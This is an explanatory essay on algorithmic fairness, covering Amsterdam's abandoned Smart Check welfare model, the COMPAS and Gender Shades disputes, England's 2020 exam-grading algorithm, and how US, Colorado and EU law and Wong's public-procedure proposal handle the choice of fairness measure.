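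Suppose there are 100 votes and three destinations. The staff, who hold 46 votes, rank them X, Y, Z, and everyone else ranks them Y, X, Z. X then gets 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 points and Y gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154, so Y wins. The other three groups can outvote the staff, but only if they all vote the same way.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the charity's dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants generally thought their involvement had made the algorithm fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

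WeBuildAI therefore addresses part of the criticism, because participants helped decide what the algorithm should aim for. But the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm, and the people who would eat the food took no part. The researchers explained that these people rarely knew how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Such stand-ins remain common. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system, ombudsmen and civil-society organisations represented citizens' interests.

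### Amsterdam's plan for a fairer check

Amsterdam went further than most public bodies by asking a group that included benefit recipients about Smart Check, a system that would affect people like them. The city began designing it in 2019, the same year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

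The fullest account of Smart Check is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. In the city's existing process, a caseworker read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people, and find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

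The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out sex and nationality, as well as details that might reveal someone's ethnic background, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it calculates each score.

They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model was therefore learning from people whom staff already suspected, and from staff's opinions about them.

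The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful flags would fall evenly on each group as a whole. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups. But their own choice has a weakness that a short formula makes clear:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

A group with a higher base rate contains fewer people whom the system could wrongly flag. If false positive shares are equal, an innocent person in that group is therefore more likely to be investigated than an innocent person in the other group.

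### The Participation Council's objections

In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. This was unusual, since citizens had almost no part in the Dutch projects that Dankloff and colleagues studied. After discussions with the Council, the developers reduced the number of variables, removing some that could introduce bias, including age.

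The Council still opposed the project and in March 2022 advised the city to stop it, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure understates how many applications had problems. But the figure does support the Council's point that the city would be processing everyone's personal data to catch a few dishonest people.

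The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have approved, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". Other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved. Elected councillors had little influence at this stage. They heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was supposed to start.

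According to the account on openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development of Smart Check. That is a fair description of participants' influence on the variables, but the Council's main advice was to stop, and the city did not follow it. Participants could change the details of the system but could not refuse it, much as in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

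### The first test

The city's analysts tested the first model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the applications that the model had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch figure divided by Dutch figure |
|---|---|---|---|
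| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Among applicants whose forms needed no investigation, it was 70% more likely to flag those without Dutch nationality. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants, so an official who used only that measure would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

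The figures conflict because the groups had different base rates, meaning the proportion of applicants who needed investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion who did not, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%. Both are far above the 7% whom caseworkers normally flagged, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary applicants. The difference in base rates may also come partly from the labels, since staff decided which applications had deserved investigation.

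The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

### Reweighting the data

The team believed that the city would cancel the project unless they could remove this bias. They used a method called reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. In a hypothetical example, the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Half of all 200 deserved it. A common version of the method chooses weights that make the rate in each group equal that overall rate:

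| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Did not deserve it | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

The weighted data no longer contain a link between nationality and the label, so a model trained on them is less likely to penalise features that are more common among non-Western applicants.

Reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the earlier applications. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

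Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was unconvinced. He pointed out that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. Hu raised the same problem about calibration. The city could check only some groups.

### Did fairness on one measure have to cost another?

Reweighting brought this improvement but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew too. Lighthouse Reports presents both increases as unavoidable.

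The example of groups A and B showed that a gain on one measure need not mean a loss on another, and the first model's figures confirm it. Suppose the city had cancelled 22.5% of non-Dutch applicants' flags, chosen at random. On average, the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have changed as follows:

| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap after cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 6.5 points |
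| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.1 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 1.5 points |

Four of the gaps shrink and none widens, but the city would miss about 80 more applications with problems for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

This is an illustration, not a policy the city should have adopted. Cancelling flags by nationality would be unequal treatment that may be unlawful, and Smart Check did not use nationality in its scores. But the example shows that the losses after reweighting came from this model and this method of repair. The impossibility theorems have no bearing on whether helping migrants must harm parents.

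### The 2023 pilot

The city then tried the reweighted model on new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, and from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the official description of Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

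According to the reporters, the model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the city could not determine whether the model discriminated. The reporters based their version on detailed results from the city, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications separately during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that they did not. If so, nobody can directly compare the model with caseworkers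 on those applications.

The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, which led it to predict far more problems than ordinary applications contain. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but the same model had treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on the earlier data. Reweighting also did not target the gap between men and women. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or staff may have judged their applications differently.

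Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model's true error rates were equal. With so few applications, the city could neither establish that the model was biased nor rule it out. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year to test and refine it.

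In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project, because the city had not shown that Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped it. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council agreed to the decision the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

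The Participation Council had asked for the same outcome 20 months earlier, and the city ran the pilot against its advice. The Council's objections may have made officials more cautious, but the published reasons for stopping concern the pilot's results. The Council ceased to exist in 2024.

### Returning to caseworkers

While testing the first model, the city checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and women than men. The first model had the opposite bias, but the pilot later showed the same pattern as the caseworkers. When the city ended Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers' decisions, which it had already found to be biased.

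Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this hard to accept. He pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision and that de Zwart's concerns about hidden and overlapping biases applied to the caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff and noted that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias.

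Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, did not think the comparison helped Smart Check. She replied that the Council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

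Berkers and Chen are right that a biased algorithm may still be better than biased staff, but the pilot did not show that Smart Check was better. According to the reporters, it increased the number of investigations, the harm the city had set out to reduce, and its errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors. Stopping it was reasonable on this evidence, but the same evidence gave the city an equally good reason to correct its caseworkers' decisions. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

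## How public dispute changes algorithms and ideas of fairness

Amsterdam's officials stopped Smart Check after hearing from people they had chosen to consult. Developers and public bodies also face challenges they did not invite, from journalists, researchers, protesters and politicians. One such challenge to COMPAS, the tool that scores American defendants, changed how researchers think about fairness.

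### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation called "Machine Bias". Its reporters had obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated a medium or high score (5 to 10) as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
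|---|---|---|
| No new charge, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new charge, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New charge, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New charge, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The tool flagged Black defendants who faced no new charge as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants who faced none, and among those who were charged again, it missed a far larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

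The near-doubling that ProPublica reported comes from comparing all defendants, not just those with similar records and backgrounds. After allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The reporters did not examine whom judges detained. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate these results. For example, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, write that ProPublica compared defendants with similar records and backgrounds, and that courts unnecessarily held the wrongly flagged people in jail.

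Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that a judge who sees a score does not know what the defendant will do, and so needs to know how often flagged defendants reoffend. That rate was similar for both races, at 63% and 59%. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong summarises the company's position as the claim that a score means the same for everyone. He labels the two sides' standards disparate treatment and disparate impact, but these legal terms do not fit well because both sides were comparing outcomes and COMPAS does not use race as an input.

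Chouldechova's equation shows how both sets of figures can be right. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three others:

- 1.63, because more Black defendants had a recorded new charge
- 1.38, because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were charged again
- 0.85, because its flags were slightly more often right for Black defendants

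The data also contained a mistake that neither side noticed at the time. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom it could not follow for two full years, but dropped non-reoffenders in the same position. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, so the rates of 51% and 39% for Black and white defendants are also too high. The mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, because analysts calculate these separately for people who did and did not reoffend. But it inflated the figures Northpointe used in its defence, making flags look more reliable than they were.

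Within months, researchers had taken up the newspaper argument over COMPAS as a mathematical problem. In the autumn of 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova separately released proofs that the competing measures of fairness conflict, and both papers discussed the dispute. That December, ProPublica reported that four groups of researchers had independently reached the same conclusion. Researchers now had to say which errors mattered and to whom, because they could no longer settle the question by finding more errors in COMPAS.

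In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington showed that several definitions of a fair test generally cannot all hold when groups differ in average performance. He was writing during an American dispute over whether tests for jobs and college places were fair to Black applicants. Interest in the question faded later in the decade, and few computer scientists knew this work when the COMPAS dispute gave their field a reason to rediscover its basic insight.

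### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

Public criticism can also lead a company to change its product. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

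Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies that the first audit had not covered. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
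| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, which improved most for the group the old versions had served worst. Both audits used the same photographs, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement. According to Geiger and colleagues, Microsoft and IBM had publicly accepted the first results and promised to do better, so the audit probably caused at least part of the change.

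It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from publicity. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first audit, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to name, and those companies may have been readier to improve. The named companies also received their results before publication, so they may have been responding to useful technical information rather than to embarrassment. However, Amazon and Kairos could read the published audit too, and their systems still made many errors six months later. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start and randomly chosen which to name.

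The repeat audit also measured only one task on one set of photographs. A company familiar with the test could improve its results on similar photographs without doing equally well elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues report that a further audit in 2020 found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems tested two years earlier. The researchers who ran that audit still called such accuracy tests a "low bar".

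By then many critics were objecting to the use of face recognition as well as its errors. Police use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, so a more accurate system could increase surveillance there. Geiger and colleagues distinguish audits that settle a factual question from those that open a wider argument about an institution, and Gender Shades did both. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The protests were the more immediate cause, though the audits had given critics evidence to cite.

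### England's exam grades in 2020

When the British government closed schools in March 2020, it also cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils in each subject. The government asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, but the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% to 38%.

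Ofqual's model therefore predicted how many pupils at each school should get each grade. When earlier exam results were available for every pupil, the formula was:

predicted share = the school's past share + (share expected from this year's pupils − share expected from past pupils)

The two expected shares came from pupils' results at age 16. Suppose 10% of a school's history pupils got an A in recent years, when their results at age 16 had predicted 12%. If the age-16 results of this year's pupils predict 20%, the model predicts 10 + (20 − 12) = 18%. A class of 20 would then get three or four A grades, which go to the pupils whom the teacher ranked highest. The next pupil gets a B, even if the teacher correctly expected an A.

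Pupils who were much stronger than their predecessors at the school had the most to lose. If nobody there had recently got an A* and this year's pupils had earlier results similar to those of previous pupils, the model would predict no A* grades, however good the best pupil's work was.

Ofqual also could not make reliable predictions for very small classes, so it used teachers' grades for classes of about five pupils or fewer and gave those grades some weight for classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and teachers' grades were more generous than the algorithm's. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

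Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39% of teachers' grades and raised 2%. Ofqual could point out that top grades had risen overall and that gaps between social groups were similar to those of earlier years. This defended the national distribution, but pupils were complaining about their individual grades. They protested outside the Department for Education, some holding rejections from universities. Lawyers prepared court cases, and MPs from the governing party joined the criticism. Scotland had already dropped its own model, which had cut the pass rate for Highers, the Scottish university entrance exams, by 15 percentage points in the most deprived areas and 7 in the richest.

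On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chair apologised and acknowledged that the grades had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. No new test of the model had appeared in those four days. The government withdrew the model because too few people would accept a grade that depended on other pupils' results.

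### Do unequal outcomes count as unfairness?

ProPublica, Buolamwini and Gebru, and the exam protesters all relied on comparisons between groups. US politicians now disagree about whether such comparisons are evidence of unfairness.

American law has treated some unequal outcomes as discrimination since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When it had to stop, it began requiring a school diploma and test scores for better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate. Supporters of this approach, known as disparate-impact law, argue that such requirements can preserve the effects of past discrimination and that intent is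 hard to prove.

President Trump's administration rejects this approach. In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. He argued that the doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers to consider race to avoid liability, when they should judge people as individuals. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute.

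Another order, in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. That order covers only government purchases, but a third order, in December 2025, addressed state laws and, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026) explains, singled out Colorado's AI law. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

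In July 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and took comments until the end of the month. The agency argues that a company deceives customers if it steers a system towards aims they do not know about. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), this would apply even if the hidden aim was to comply with anti-discrimination law. The advocacy group EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a state law is not deception and that the FTC has no power to override such a law. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputed that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

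Neither side is right in every case. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with chronic conditions as the target, the model got worse at finding patients with high costs and better at finding sick ones. The change would not have deceived customers who wanted to help sick patients. But if a company cancels some correct flags to equalise two groups, the system will miss more cases however the target is defined, and customers have good reason to want to know about it.

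### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that required companies to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended unequal effects, in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses criticised its cost, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case.

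The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's claim that companies can prevent unequal outcomes only by using characteristics such as race and sex when they build their models. The department also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that the law never expressly told companies to build an ideology into their models.

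The department's first argument applies to some fixes better than others. Equalising COMPAS's false positive rates by changing thresholds would require a court to treat defendants differently according to race. But the new healthcare target helped Black patients even though the model did not use race. The researchers needed to know patients' race only to discover the problem.

No court settled the question before the law changed. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which had support from both parties. The table draws on that text and on the list of deletions in EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*:

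| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports on discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice and explanation for people who get a bad decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Right to correct false information | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

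The sponsors described the new version as a balance between consumers and business. One argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. The law also requires human reviewers to have training, look at the main evidence, have the power to overrule the system, and not simply accept its output. Existing discrimination law still applies to companies that build or use these systems, and a court can divide the blame between them.

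The new law nevertheless moves much of the work of finding unfairness from companies to individuals. A rejected applicant can find a wrong address in their own file, but needs data on many other people to find out that a system rejects one group more often. The deleted impact assessments might have produced such data. The law also does not list policing or criminal courts among the fields it covers, so COMPAS and PredPol would probably fall outside it. A Colorado hospital that used the cost-based score to select patients would have to give them little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

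The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's case could delay it. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on detailed rules later that month.

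### The European Union's approach

European law is more settled on unequal outcomes. Since 2000, the EU has banned indirect discrimination (the European counterpart of disparate impact) against ethnic groups, unless the rule that causes it is a necessary and appropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Similar bans cover sex, age, disability and religion in employment.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties to look for such problems in advance. Providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and the courts, must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias if other data would not be enough. If a system keeps learning after release, they must guard against feedback loops.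 For many of these systems, public bodies must also assess the effects on rights before first use.

The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a largest acceptable gap. One provider could therefore use the false positive share, as Amsterdam did, while another used a different measure. This leaves room for judgement about each setting, but it also lets a provider choose the measure that makes its system look best.

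These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, arguing that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready. Civil-rights groups objected that people would go without protection while the use of such systems spread. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed the later dates in 2026. The European dispute is therefore mainly about when and how companies must check for unequal outcomes, while the American one is about whether they must check at all.

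### Wong's case for a public procedure

Politicians and regulators are now deciding questions that engineers once treated as their own. Wong argues that this is right, because choosing a fairness measure is primarily a political decision and only secondarily a technical one.

Wong starts from what he calls the technical view, in which researchers take a definition of fairness as given and build it into an algorithm. This works only if people already agree on the definition, but they do not, and mathematical proofs show that an algorithm usually cannot satisfy all the popular definitions at once. The choice of measure also affects things other than fairness. For example, a court that flags fewer defendants to reduce false positives may release more people who go on to commit violent crimes. Different measures also serve different people, such as judges and defendants. Wong concludes that people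 put at significant risk by the choice should have a say in it.

The proofs support less of this than Wong suggests, because they show that the measures conflict but not that each is equally reasonable. Hedden could accept every proof and still hold that fairness requires calibration but not the other measures. Wong handles this objection by assumption, explicitly limiting his argument to cases in which people reasonably disagree and several options are morally defensible. His argument is good within those limits.

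For such cases he borrows a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare. No country can pay for every treatment, and people disagree about which to leave out. Daniels and Sabin proposed that patients can accept a refusal as legitimate if the decision-making process meets four conditions. Applied to algorithms, they are:

- Publicity: the organisation publishes its choice of measure and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language who will gain and who will lose.
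- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and a broad range of affected people take part in the discussion.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the choice, and the organisation can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Regulation: a public authority makes sure that organisations meet the other three conditions.

Wong thinks Northpointe partly met the publicity condition when it explained its measure after ProPublica's criticism. The case of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, shows why his addition about plain language matters. Ofqual consulted the public in April 2020 and received more than 12,000 responses, but it published the full details of its model only on results day. Respondents could comment on the principle of adjusting the grades teachers gave, but they didn't know whose grades would fall.

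Critics have complained that nobody has defined "fair-minded". Wong therefore considers replacing the relevance condition with one from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers should seek reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since some people will lose whatever happens, this means choosing the option most acceptable to those who like it least. In England, a pupil who lost a university place because of earlier pupils' results had a very strong objection to the model. Teachers' generous grades harmed many people slightly, for instance by making top grades less informative to employers. The condition therefore seems to favour the teachers' grades. But a pupil with an unusually strict teacher could also lose a place, and Wong concedes that the condition provides no way to compare competing claims.

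### Can majorities be trusted with minorities' interests?

Making fairness a political question risks letting a majority choose a measure that suits itself. Welfare claimants, for example, are less willing than other people to accept wrongful rejections in return for faster decisions, and most voters are not claimants.

Wong's procedure offers some protection because it does not count votes. He criticises a project that let the public vote on which information an algorithm could use, because voters do not exchange reasons. Under Badano's condition, decision-makers also may not override vulnerable people's claims for the sake of overall efficiency. But somebody must judge whether the reasons are good enough, and that person may overlook the same things as the majority. Wong also warns that formal debate may exclude people who do not express their views as arguments, and he leaves open whether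 non-citizens should take part.

Constitutional and discrimination law can set limits that a majority cannot easily remove, but these limits are also in dispute. Civil-rights groups see disparate-impact law as protection for minorities, while the Justice Department argued that Colorado's elected legislature had violated individuals' right to equal treatment. A public procedure can choose among fairness measures only after courts or legislators have decided which ones are lawful.

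### Which systems attract attention?

People publicly dispute only a small share of the algorithms that make decisions about them. The exam model was unusually easy to challenge because hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning, and many could compare them with their teachers' expectations. Patients whom the healthcare score ranked too low had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos in 2018 suggest that criticism of one company does not reliably lead its competitors to change.

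Even when a system attracts attention, outsiders may see only part of it. Geiger and colleagues describe an audit of the hiring company HireVue that found no bias but did not cover the company's most controversial features, including facial analysis. The makers of ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots in cities, resisted a full audit.

Wong's regulation condition is meant to address this problem, because a legal duty applies whether or not a journalist takes an interest. How well such a duty works depends on enforcement. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties in the 2026 law, and a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation before facing action. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two fifths of one full-time post. With so little staff time, the attorney general will probably still depend on complaints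 and news reports to decide what to investigate.

### What replaces a withdrawn algorithm?

A successful campaign against an algorithm may leave people with an equally unfair human process. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. England returned to teachers' judgements, which deprived fewer pupils of a university place but were not neutral either. When the country relied on teachers' grades again in 2021, the share of A and A* grades rose by about nine percentage points at private schools and six at comprehensives. Those figures do not prove that private-school teachers graded more generously, because private-school pupils may have lost less teaching during the pandemic. But nobody could check the judgement behind each grade as outsiders had checked Ofqual's formula.

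This is a reason to compare an algorithm with its likely replacement, but it doesn't justify keeping every algorithm. England's replacement was arguably better for the pupils with the strongest complaints, even though it was less consistent. Wong's procedure could help with the comparison, since its four conditions aren't specific to software. Daniels and Sabin designed them for human decisions about medical treatment. A city could publish how its caseworkers choose whom to investigate, give its reasons and let claimants challenge the results.

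Current laws seldom require this. Discrimination law covers decisions by people as well as machines, but the newer duties to explain and review decisions often apply only when a computer is involved. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a rejected job applicant can ask for human review if a computer-generated score influenced the decision, but not if a manager decided without one.
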